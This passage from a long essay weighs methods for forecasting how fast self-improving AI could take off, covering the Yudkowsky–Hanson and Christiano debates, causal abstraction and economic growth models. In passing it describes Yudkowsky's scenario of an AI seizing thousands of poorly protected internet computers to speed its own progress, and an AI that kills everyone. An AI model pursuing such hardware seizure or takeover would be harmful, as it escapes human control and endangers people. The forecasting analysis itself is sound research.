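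Yudkowsky replied that the new loop was of an importantly different type, and that extending the old trends to it was like working out how a bird would fly above the atmosphere. A description too coarse to include the loop couldn't be used to show that the loop made no difference. This is a fair objection to simply extending the old growth rates, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. Hanson's examples give some reason to doubt that it is, since people could also have said that farming closed a loop that had never been closed before.

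According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the leading defender of gradual change is now Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In 2018 he revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added his own, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in a long written exchange. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. It would change the world almost as much and would also help to improve AI, only more slowly. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, although it would be far faster than any growth the world economy has known.

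A slow takeoff in this sense is compatible with an explosion. If world output followed the equation above, Christiano's four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling for any *a* between 1 and 3, even though all these curves reach infinity in finite time. At *a* = 3 each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before, so a one-year doubling immediately follows a four-year doubling. So he and Yudkowsky disagree less about whether the feedback is strong than about whether a smooth curve can describe its effects.

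Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. Fermi's reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so, but that was of little practical use. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't just slightly slower than the Flyer. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Regulations can also keep progress from showing up in economic figures, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. He mainly expects the economy to grow by about 5% a year, without ever doubling in four years, until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

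Christiano responds to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and that an ability to do science appeared as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky objects that this only gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution and doesn't show that AI will follow the particular curve Christiano's argument requires. Yudkowsky thinks the human case shows that a small change in design can sometimes produce many abilities at once.

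Yudkowsky's examples show that a near miss can be worthless, so Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise alone. They don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky picked cases that have a threshold. In the AI Impacts survey, large jumps were rare even though the researchers were looking for them. There is also some direct evidence on weaker AI researchers. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI that cannot yet do the most important research alone has already sped up research considerably, though that speedup is far from doubling world output.

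### Predicting a direction

Yudkowsky has never claimed that causal reasoning of this kind yields a timetable. In 2008 he listed several events that could abruptly change an AI's rate of progress, such as the AI taking over thousands of poorly protected computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made the AI improve only ten times as fast, each later improvement would run on all the extra hardware. He thought a feedback loop would magnify the effects of such jumps and bottlenecks until no equation could predict its path, so he stuck to "qualitative predictions."

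He was just as open about this when he criticised Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Hanson had modelled a society that could cheaply copy software versions of human minds. Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger and above all better-designed minds would matter more than extra copies, and admitted that he could make only "vague qualitative predictions" about them. But he argued that Hanson's estimate of growth must be too low, since each of these factors would speed growth up. Hanson replied that modellers who leave out a factor don't necessarily think it negligible, and that every model leaves out something important.

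This kind of correction works only if the omitted factors all push the same way. Slow experiments, scarce chips and harder problems push the other way, and a forecaster who doesn't know how large each effect is can't work out the net effect. The claim that faster researchers make faster progress still holds, because it compares two cases in which everything else is the same, but a forecast has to account for everything else that changes.

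Yudkowsky's own list of possible outcomes in 2008 was correspondingly broad. In one, an AI less intelligent than its programmers but much faster improves itself to the level of a very clever human and then far beyond. In another, programmers who thoroughly understand intelligence build an AI that modifies itself with great care. In a third, an AI performs many tasks very well but can't redesign itself, and researchers raise it fairly smoothly to the level of an average human. He thought the third less likely, but knew of no effect that would rule it out.

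## Choosing which features to keep: abstraction

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about most of the history they discussed but disagreed about which past events self-improving AI resembles. The answer depends on which features we use to describe self-improving AI.

### Describing a hammer

Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, a post from November 2008, illustrates this with a hammer. To calculate how much energy a hammer delivers, you need its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil, but not its colour. To decide whether it would look good on a wall, you need its colour and texture instead. In a lightning storm, its length and conductivity matter. An economist may need only its price and the number sold.

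Whether something is similar to a hammer depends on why we are asking. Hanson imagines a mask with much the same texture and colours as a hammer. Those similarities don't help us work out how hard the hammer would be to carry in a tool kit, but they are what a decorator needs to know. He therefore rejects Yudkowsky's distinction between "surface" and "deep" features, because what matters is whether a feature is relevant to the question.

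Hanson preferred to analyze self-improving AI using the categories of growth economics. He thought that, in those categories, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to self-improving AI.

The hammer is an easy case because we already know which features matter for each purpose. People have long used hammers, and physicists can explain why the mass of the head affects the blow. With self-improving AI, people still disagree about which features matter.

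### Categories that contain their conclusions

Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that an abstraction is never neutral, because it leads people to "lump these things together for predictive purposes". Hanson had been using the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI. Yudkowsky thought this nearly settled the argument before it had begun. Once the four share a name, it seems natural to predict that the fourth will go like the other three.

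Yudkowsky also argued that choosing an abstraction itself requires causal reasoning. Hanson had given the example that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky replied that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but would be very awkward to pack. We notice this by imagining someone trying to fit the pin into the kit, and then we add shape to the list. He wanted Hanson to explain the causal picture that led him to group farming with AI.

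Hanson had said he thought of the earlier transitions as sudden increases in growth, and Yudkowsky asked whether the category really came from that. A category defined by its outcome is awkward to use for forecasting, because nobody can know whether self-improving AI belongs in it until growth has sped up. Until then, the category can only suggest what a speed-up would be like if one happened. Hanson answered that a sudden speed-up was a distinctive feature of Yudkowsky's own scenario. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether growth will speed up at all.

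One reader commented that Yudkowsky's preferred category, the "optimization process", was just as broad as Hanson's. It covers natural selection, human engineers and self-improving AI. If we describe the arrival of humans as a change of optimiser that transformed the world, it seems natural to expect the next change of optimiser to do the same. So Yudkowsky's category also comes close to assuming its conclusion.

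### Whether an abstraction has earned trust

Two weeks later, in a post called *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson proposed a rule for choosing between abstractions. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone with doubts should test them on questions where many similar forecasts can be made over a short time and compared with those of rival methods. He thought that because abstractions are easy to invent, we should likewise insist that they prove useful on familiar problems before we apply them to unfamiliar ones.

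Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have worked before humans existed. A forecaster then could have used only abstractions that had succeeded in a world without human intelligence. Hanson conceded that such a forecaster might not have had enough evidence to forecast decently. His rule protects forecasters from untested abstractions, but may leave them without a suitable one when an event is very different from anything before it.

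Yudkowsky's main reply, *Underconstrained Abstractions*, was that fitting the past is weak support for an abstraction if many others would fit equally well. His example was a theory of economic growth in which people create new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine *N* ideas three at a time, the number of possible combinations is

*N*!/(3!(*N* − 3)!).

A hundred ideas give 161,700 combinations of three, and a thousand give about 166 million. There will soon be far more ideas than anyone can explore, so progress depends on the number of people exploring them. But this conclusion assumes only that ideas outnumber explorers. Any other theory with a surplus of ideas would fit the same data, so the data don't support the claim that people combine ideas in threes. Yudkowsky also doubted that good ideas are in surplus, and said his friends in venture capital would laugh at the suggestion.

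Theories that agree about the past may disagree about what happens when AI joins the research. A million extra researchers could find a great many good ideas if such ideas are plentiful, but most of them will find nothing new if good ideas are scarce. The record of transistor counts behind Moore's law also fits more than one theory. The growth could depend on calendar time, on researchers' thinking, or on investment in factories and research, which would have had to grow even faster than the chips improved. If it depends on investment, a forecaster would need to know how long investors could keep increasing their spending.

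Yudkowsky said that anyone who criticises other people's abstractions should ask the same question of their own. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's abstractions would do badly. For example, he said the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to support Yudkowsky's claim about natural selection.

Hanson made a related objection the same day in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. In his example, a company tells investors that it has studied many models of demand for its product, and that in almost all of them demand grows either very slowly or very fast. The slow models would lose the investors a million dollars, but the fast ones would make them billions, so the company calls itself a great investment even if the chance of fast growth is only 0.1%. Hanson answered that very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions. The number of explosive models on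 the list shows only which models the company thought of. Yudkowsky's claim that AI will either stall or explode also relied on the shapes of possible curves, and Hanson said that finding explosive models is little evidence of whether an explosion will happen. Yudkowsky replied that companies such as Microsoft and Google did grow explosively, so no general law prevents it, but Hanson had claimed only that explosions are rare.

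### Changing the parts and changing the summary

Research on causal models has since produced a more exact test of an abstraction. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) sets out when a simple model and a detailed one can both be correct causal descriptions of the same thing. For example, a litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, but engineers usually describe it by its temperature and pressure. To predict the pressure after the gas is heated, you could calculate how the heat changes the motion of every molecule and work out the pressure from that. Or you could treat the heating as a rise in temperature and use the simple model. The simple model passes the test if both methods give the same answer for every change you want to consider.

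We can write *τ* for the rule that turns the details into a summary. If *i* is a change to the details and *ω*(*i*) is the matching change to the summary, the test requires that

*τ*(result of *i* in the detailed model) = result of *ω*(*i*) in the simple model.

When the results are uncertain, both sides must have the same probabilities.

Total cholesterol fails this test. Medical researchers once thought it was an important cause of heart disease, and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments suggested that higher total cholesterol increased the risk, and others that it reduced the risk. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the total combining two kinds of cholesterol. According to the medical consensus they cite, LDL increases the risk of heart disease and HDL reduces it.

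Suppose each unit of LDL adds 2 points to a patient's risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 3 (these numbers are invented). The table compares three diets.

| Diet | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| B | 0 | +10 | +10 | −30 |
| C | +6 | +4 | +10 | 0 |

The diets all raise the total by 10, so a model that includes only the total must wrongly predict the same effect for all of them. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) adds a third component, VLDL, and shows that even "raise total cholesterol" is an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't specify which component should change.

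In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) warn against adding quantities together whenever the same sum can lead to different outcomes. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages are safe to use in a simple class of models where every part has the same total effect.

Total cholesterol could still have seemed reliable for years. If every known diet had added three units of LDL for each unit of HDL, each four-unit rise in total cholesterol would have added three points to the risk score. The total would have predicted heart disease perfectly until someone invented a diet that raised only HDL. A summary can therefore predict the effects of every change people have tried and still fail for a new one.

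Beckers and Halpern show that the 2017 test for a summary is easy to pass when few changes are considered. In their extreme case, with no changes and only one possible starting condition, two unrelated models each pass as a summary of the other. This is close to a formal version of Yudkowsky's complaint about underconstrained abstractions. Beckers and Halpern propose stricter definitions to rule out such cases, partly by having the summary determine which changes match.

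The test also requires people to agree on which real actions count as a given change. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she expects that changing B will leave A unchanged. When Omar changes B and A changes too, she tells him he must have interfered with A by mistake. Anyone who, like Sofia, accepts an experiment only when it gives the result they predicted can never find out that their model is wrong.

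### Whether research effort is one quantity

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about a summary of this kind in the comments on *Underconstrained Abstractions*. Hanson said that economists' simplest models combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky objected that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He said that having a hundred times as many software developers achieves far less than giving the original developers a hundred times as many years.

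A hypothetical research project shows how the single quantity could fail. Suppose 40 weeks of thinking must happen in sequence, because each step depends on the last, and another 600 weeks of work can be divided among any number of people. A team of ten needs 40 weeks for the first part and 60 for the second, or 100 weeks in total. The table shows what happens if the team's research effort increases, either because it has more researchers or because the same ten think faster.

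| Research effort | Time with more researchers | Time with faster researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 95 weeks | 91 weeks |
| 2 times | 70 weeks | 50 weeks |
| 10 times | 46 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 100 times | 41 weeks | 1 week |

Each row shows two different outcomes for the same research effort, so effort alone can't predict the outcome. When effort rises by 10%, the two times differ by only four weeks, which would be easy to miss, but when it rises a hundredfold the difference is enormous. Human research has grown mainly by adding people, whose brains all run at about the same speed. Its history is therefore like a set of diets that always change LDL and HDL in the same proportion. AI could be the first researcher whose speed can change a great deal.

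Yudkowsky argued that chips a hundred times as fast must help at least as much as speeding up time a hundredfold, because their owner could run the same AI researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or choose whatever mixture works best. This holds for the time researchers spend thinking, but waiting for experiments would add the same number of weeks to both columns. The owner also has this choice only if the new hardware can run each researcher faster. If it mostly runs more copies in parallel, the left-hand column is the better guide.

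Human and AI researchers may differ in more than speed. If METR is right about the limits of Anthropic's AI, an extra thousand hours of its work on the most important stages of training would probably achieve less than the same amount of work by good human researchers, though it might achieve more on routine code. Copies of one AI may also share blind spots, so the thousandth copy might add less than a thousandth person with different ideas.

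Research effort is still a better summary than total cholesterol, because extra people and extra copies of an AI should both usually help, whereas LDL and HDL push the risk of heart disease in opposite directions. A forecaster who uses research effort may predict the direction of a change correctly but be badly wrong about its size. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes how to measure how far a summary is from passing the test, which would show whether the error is tolerable. But the measurement compares the summary with a detailed model, and nobody has a reliable detailed model of AI research. Without one, we can't show that a summary is good, though we can show that it is bad by finding two equal totals with different results.

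An AI company could look for such a pair by giving the same problem to many slow copies of an AI and to a few fast ones. This would be a test on a familiar problem, as Hanson recommends. The company would have to decide in advance what counts as doubling research effort. Otherwise, if twice as many copies made little difference, someone could claim, as Sofia did, that the effort hadn't really doubled.

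Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from that of other workers. Economists who write equations for AI research still have to choose how to do this.

### Asking only what physics allows

Forecasters can also use abstraction to learn what is possible. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this exploratory engineering. He designs a device on paper and checks it against known physics, leaving aside who might build it or with what tools. *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law".

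His favourite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who in 1903 published an equation for the speed a rocket can reach:

*v* = *u* × ln(*M*/*m*).

Here *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *M* is the mass of the rocket with its fuel and *m* is its mass without fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9 kilometres per second, allowing for losses on the way up. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, *M*/*m* must be about 20, so fuel must make up 95% of the rocket's mass at launch. That is difficult but possible, and easier if the rocket drops its empty tanks as it climbs. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler as saying that, in the early twentieth century, people understood the physics of rockets but lacked the engineering expertise and metalworking techniques to build large ones.

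A workable design sets only a lower bound on what future technology could do, because someone might later find a better one. Physical laws can also set upper bounds. They rule out perpetual motion machines, for example, which Laplace's rule can't do. These bounds don't depend on past cases, which makes them attractive for forecasting a technology without precedent.

But Tsiolkovsky's equation contains only speeds and masses. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, and the equation would have been just as true if that had happened in 1930, in 2100 or never. To predict a date, Tsiolkovsky would have needed to know when metalworkers could make light enough tanks and which governments would pay for them. Exploratory engineering deliberately leaves these things out. It also can't supply the probability that people will build a possible device, because that depends on whether they want it, can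 afford it and can find a way to make it with the tools they have.

Drexler applied the method to machines that would build objects with atomic precision, most thoroughly in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), the Oxford Martin School's summary of one of his lectures, says that the method answers "a limited yet illuminating range of questions". Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether such manufacturing is feasible, how it could be developed, or when, if ever. The disagreement about feasibility shows that even the bounds are only as reliable as the design. A machine that exists only on paper can obey every law its designer checked and still fail because the designer left something out, as Castle Bravo's designers left out the contribution of lithium-7.

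Physics also gives some reason to think that machines could think much faster than people. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while an ordinary computer chip performed two billion steps a second, twenty million times as many. But this comparison is weaker evidence than one of Drexler's designs, because it doesn't include a program that would use those steps to think. Yudkowsky said that people had incredibly fast computers but didn't know how to use them for thinking.

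In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used a comparison like this to predict when AI would arrive. He estimated how much computing power the brain uses, then extended Moore's law to see when a supercomputer would have as much. By Yudkowsky's account, this led Moravec to expect AI by about 2008. The supercomputers of 2008 were more powerful than he had predicted, but nobody had worked out how to make them think.

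## Extending the sequence of past economic accelerations

Hanson's own forecast reduces human history to one feature, the size of the world economy. He divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which the economy grew at a roughly constant exponential rate, and measures how much faster each mode was than the one before. If the next mode outpaces industry by as much as industry outpaced farming, the world economy will double about every two weeks.

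The calculation is in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in May 2000. Earlier researchers had fitted curves to human population. Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to look at economic output over such a long period.

### Estimating output from population

Economists have estimates of world output for the last century or two, but for earlier times they have to work from population estimates. Brad De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley, used these to extend the output series back to one million BC. When most people live near subsistence, extra output mainly feeds extra people, so output stays roughly in proportion to population. De Long also allowed for small changes in income per person. Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that between the early nineteenth century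 and about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and that De Long applied this relationship to prehistoric population growth rates.

Hanson distrusted De Long's figures for dates before 10,000 BC, which came from forty-year-old speculations by a single author. He replaced them with two newer estimates, 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in about 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points, each expressing world output as the number of people it could support at subsistence. He also added the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as an earlier, non-economic mode.

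### Combining the modes

Hanson first modelled output as a sum of exponential curves. Each curve grows at its own constant rate, and a fast one that starts out tiny eventually overtakes the slower ones. Four curves matched the data with an average error of 1.8%, but Hanson couldn't easily interpret the one that took over in 1730 and doubled every 58 years. It seemed to be necessary only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a sum of two curves allows.

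He then tried a formula that lets each transition be sharp or gradual:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here *x* is the output of the old mode, *y* is the output of the new one, and *a* sets how sharp the transition is. (This *a* is unrelated to the exponent in the feedback equation dy/dt = y^a.) Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, formula. When *a* is 1, C is the sum of *x* and *y*. When *a* is very large, C is almost exactly the larger of the two, so the economy switches abruptly from the old growth rate to the new one.

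Values of *a* near zero make the transition very slow. At any moment, the growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weight on the new mode is y^a/(x^a + y^a). When the new mode is a thousandth the size of the old one, its weight is less than one in ten million if *a* is 2.4, which is too small to notice, but already 34% if *a* is 0.094.

Hanson's fit produced those values for the arrivals of farming and industry. With three curves combined this way, the average error was 1.7%.

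| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Halvings of the doubling time | Doublings of output | Sharpness (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | about 16, of brain size | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson attributes the difference in sharpness to how the modes interacted. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming quickly replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm equipment.

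World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, so his figure of 6.3 years for industry is not an observation. It would mean growth of nearly 12% a year. Hanson explains the gap by saying that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition, which is also why the table has industry overtaking farming only in 2020. This explanation requires counting much of what people would normally call the industrial economy as part of the farming mode.

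### The two-week forecast

To extend the table by one row, Hanson assumes that every transition's speed-up is drawn from the same distribution, so the earlier speed-ups are a sample of what the next one could be. The transition from farming to industry halved the doubling time 7.2 times, a reduction by a factor of 2^7.2, or about 147. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by 147 gives a next doubling time of a little over two weeks. The other two speed-ups in the table give similar answers.

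Hanson estimates the date of the next transition in the same way, by assuming that industry will last through about as many doublings as an earlier mode did. But industry had already gone through more doublings than hunting or farming, so by those comparisons the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts through as many doublings as the growth of brains did, the date is 2072. Counting only each mode's own growth while it was dominant changes the dates to 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concludes that his estimates of timing are less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

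He also worked out what such a transition would look like if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution and first became noticeable in 2041. In 2040 the growth rate would be less than 0.4% above its previous level (for example, 4.016% a year instead of 4%), and in 2041 it would be 6% above. By 2047, if nothing got in the way, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Anyone relying on output statistics would have very little warning.

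### How much the forecast depends on the model

Hanson preferred the CES model, but the plain sum of four curves fits the data almost as well and has the same number of adjustable parameters. The table compares the two models' predictions if the next transition repeats one of the earlier speed-ups.

| Speed-up that repeats | Next doubling time, CES model | Next doubling time, plain sum |
|---|---|---|
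| Brain growth to hunting | 2.1 weeks | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 1.3 weeks | 0.05 years (18 days) |
| Farming to industry | 2.3 weeks | |
| Farming to the 58-year mode | | 1 year |
| The 58-year mode to industry | | 4 years |

The models disagree because the plain sum splits the industrial revolution into two smaller speed-ups of about 15 times and 4 times. Counting that period as two events instead of one raises the longest doubling time in the sample from a couple of weeks to four years.

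With so few past speed-ups to go on, the next one could also differ from them much more than they differ from each other. Suppose the number of halvings follows a bell curve, which Hanson doesn't assume. Based on the three speed-ups in the CES model, the standard 95% range for the next doubling time runs from three and a half days to seven weeks. Based on the four in the plain sum, it runs from about three hours to nearly five centuries, so it includes a large slowdown. The two-week forecast looks precise because three numbers agree, and one of them compares the growth of an economy with the growth of brains.

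Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next hundred years. World output grew by a factor of 37. The plain sum predicted a factor of 35, while the CES model predicted only 22 because it placed the transition to industry around 2060. The CES model, which produced the two-week forecast, therefore did worse on the only test that resembles forecasting, although its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time hardly changed.

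The forecast also changed between versions of the work. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. In May 2000 he expected weeks. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he said that past transitions had multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250, so an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months, while dividing the 6.3 years in the earlier paper gives roughly a week to a month.

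The oldest data are weaker still. Only two points lie before 10,000 BC, and they largely determine the estimated growth rate of the hunting mode. Roodman found problems with both. The first, 10,000 people in 2 million BC, comes from genetic evidence about how many individuals left descendants alive today, so the actual population may have been larger. The second, half a million people, comes from a 1984 paper that multiplied an inhabited area by a population density. When Roodman redid the multiplication he got 9.65 million, and the paper's author agreed that there was probably a mistake. With the corrected figure, the population would have shrunk over the next 700,000 years to the roughly 4 million that Hanson gives for the start of farming. De Long's figures for recent centuries include an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied products, but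 he made no such allowance for earlier centuries.

In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson tried to check the model against other evidence. The model implies that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was almost at full speed 5,000 years ago. He thinks recent archaeology supports this over the popular idea of a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. But he assumes that farming arrived about as gradually as industry did, whereas in the fitted model it arrived far more sharply.

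### The same history as one continuous acceleration

De Long's figures also fit a description with no separate modes. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, they suggest that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic, and we can write it as

growth rate = s × y^B

where *y* is the size of the economy and *s* and *B* are constants. This is the feedback equation dy/dt = y^a again, with an exponent of 1 + *B*, so *y* grows exponentially if *B* is zero and reaches infinity at a definite date if *B* is above zero.

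In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the pattern. More people have more ideas, and anyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Better ideas produce more food, and while people live near subsistence, more food means more people. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years, and his main estimates of *B* were slightly above 1.

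Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the equation to world output since 10,000 BC. His version includes random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention, and lets each shock affect all later growth. He estimated *B* at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the pattern held exactly, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that would take 9, and output would become infinite after about 41 years, around 2060. Roodman's median date for infinity is earlier, 2047, because his model predicts faster growth than the world has had recently.

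He doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He takes the prediction as a sign that something the model leaves out must eventually matter, and that the economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up to the model, simulated output rose steeply and then collapsed to zero.

Hanson had tried a hyperbola and rejected it. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, far worse than either of his own models. But those models had more parameters, which usually lets a model match past data more closely whether or not it is right. Roodman also objects that Hanson's model has no theory behind it. Taken literally, it implies that the beginnings of farming and industry already existed two million years ago, each growing at its own fixed rate until it became large enough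 to notice.

Roodman's model fits poorly in the same periods that led Hanson to use separate modes. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and has fallen further and further behind its predictions since 1960. If the model were right, the actual figures should fall above and below its predictions at random. The predicted date also depends on the data used. Other selections from Roodman's series give median dates of 2041 and 2060, and De Long's figures up to 2000 give a median of 2022.

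### Garfinkel's doubts and the replies

The two descriptions differ most about the period between the arrivals of farming and industry. In Hanson's, growth holds fairly steady for thousands of years, while in Kremer's and Roodman's it gradually accelerates. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that the data for this period are too poor to choose between them. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. When he fitted the equation to population up to 1700, the plausible values of *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that allows both steady growth and considerable acceleration.

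Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but a single change in how the economy worked would explain that too. Garfinkel finds such a change plausible because much else was different, including institutions, culture and energy sources. He illustrates his doubts about Kremer's theory with an example he admits is unfair. If the world of 10,000 BC had today's population, the theory could imply that those hunter-gatherers would soon innovate faster than we do.

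Paul Christiano, whose predictions of gradual AI takeoff rely partly on this history, replied in the comments. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold, turning 4 million people into more than 50 billion by AD 1. In that case, growth must have sped up well before the factories. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is believable. Christiano agreed that the estimates for AD 1 could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

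Christiano thought that if the data couldn't settle the question, forecasters should favour the simpler model, and he considered a single noisy acceleration simpler than three modes with two jumps between them. He added that three exponentials are a very poor fit to the data after 1500, which are more reliable. Garfinkel instead gave more weight to economic historians, who usually describe the industrial revolution as a break with the past. Christiano suspected that their accounts were no more reliable than the population figures.

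Roodman replied that testing whether a model fits requires saying how its errors should behave. Without that, anyone can claim that population follows the outline of the Manhattan skyline and call the differences random error. For example, if a curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps rising, the errors after 1950 will all have the same sign, so a statistician can tell that they aren't random. Garfinkel agreed that he had never said exactly what result would have confirmed the hypothesis, and that he had often tested whether *B* was 1 when any value above zero leads to infinity.

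Roodman conceded that growth may really have accelerated in separate episodes, since his model's errors show a pattern, but he doubted that this makes the future much calmer. If the economy doubled every two weeks in one growth mode, and that mode lasted nine doublings, it would end after 18 weeks. In a successor 150 times as fast, the economy would double about every two hours. An endless series of ever-faster modes would therefore also reach infinity in finite time. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series and considered only one more mode. Garfinkel thought that someone convinced by the episodic view should put the chance of at least one more jump in growth above 50%.

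### Applying the sequence to self-improving AI

The sequence is most useful for judging the size and speed of a change that might otherwise seem absurd. Hunting and farming each increased world output by a factor of a few hundred, and each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the last. A Roman merchant who extrapolated from the farming era would have thought a doubling time of 15 years impossible. Sounding impossible to us is likewise a poor reason to reject a doubling time of two weeks, though the rival models show that one or four years would fit the past about as well.

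None of the 54 data points is about machines, so Hanson had to argue separately in IEEE Spectrum that machine intelligence could cause the next transition. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so replacing human labour would affect nearly everything, whereas an improvement to one small sector can't transform the whole economy. Companies could also build machine workers much faster than parents can raise children, and the cost of those workers would fall as computers became cheaper. Forecasters could accept this causal argument without believing in growth modes.

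It also differs from the argument for an intelligence explosion. Hanson expected the machines to be software copies of human brains, and he said that his forecast didn't depend on how quickly they became more intelligent. On his account, the economy could enter a new growth mode without self-improving AI. AI could also improve rapidly while the rest of the economy kept growing slowly.

Hanson's formula suggests looking for the cause of a new growth mode among things that are still small, because the mode should already be growing at its own fast rate long before it affects total output. He noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double, and cautiously suggested that the spread of specialist knowledge might have distinguished industry from earlier modes. Someone in 1750 would have struggled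 to pick out journals from everything else that was small and growing fast, because most such things slow down before they affect the whole economy.

A single figure for world output also can't show where a transition will start or who will benefit. The total would be the same whether one company owned all the machines or a million companies did.

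## Feedback models built from growth economics

Hanson's growth modes describe how fast output grew but not why. Economists who study innovation explain growth with causal models in which researchers produce ideas and the existing stock of ideas affects how easily they find more. Several groups have recently adapted these models to self-improving AI by adding a feedback loop in which better ideas also lead to more researchers.

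### Software that supplies its own researchers

Many of the recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by how little computing power developers need to train a system to a given level. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which *A* improves, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The constant λ shows how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The constant β shows how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

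growth rate of *A* = L^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time *A* doubles. *A* grows steadily only if the number of researchers keeps rising. Chan and colleagues note that this has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. During steady growth, the numerator and denominator of the fraction rise at the same rate, so *A* doubles λ/β times for each doubling of *L*. This ratio is the returns to research effort, *r*.

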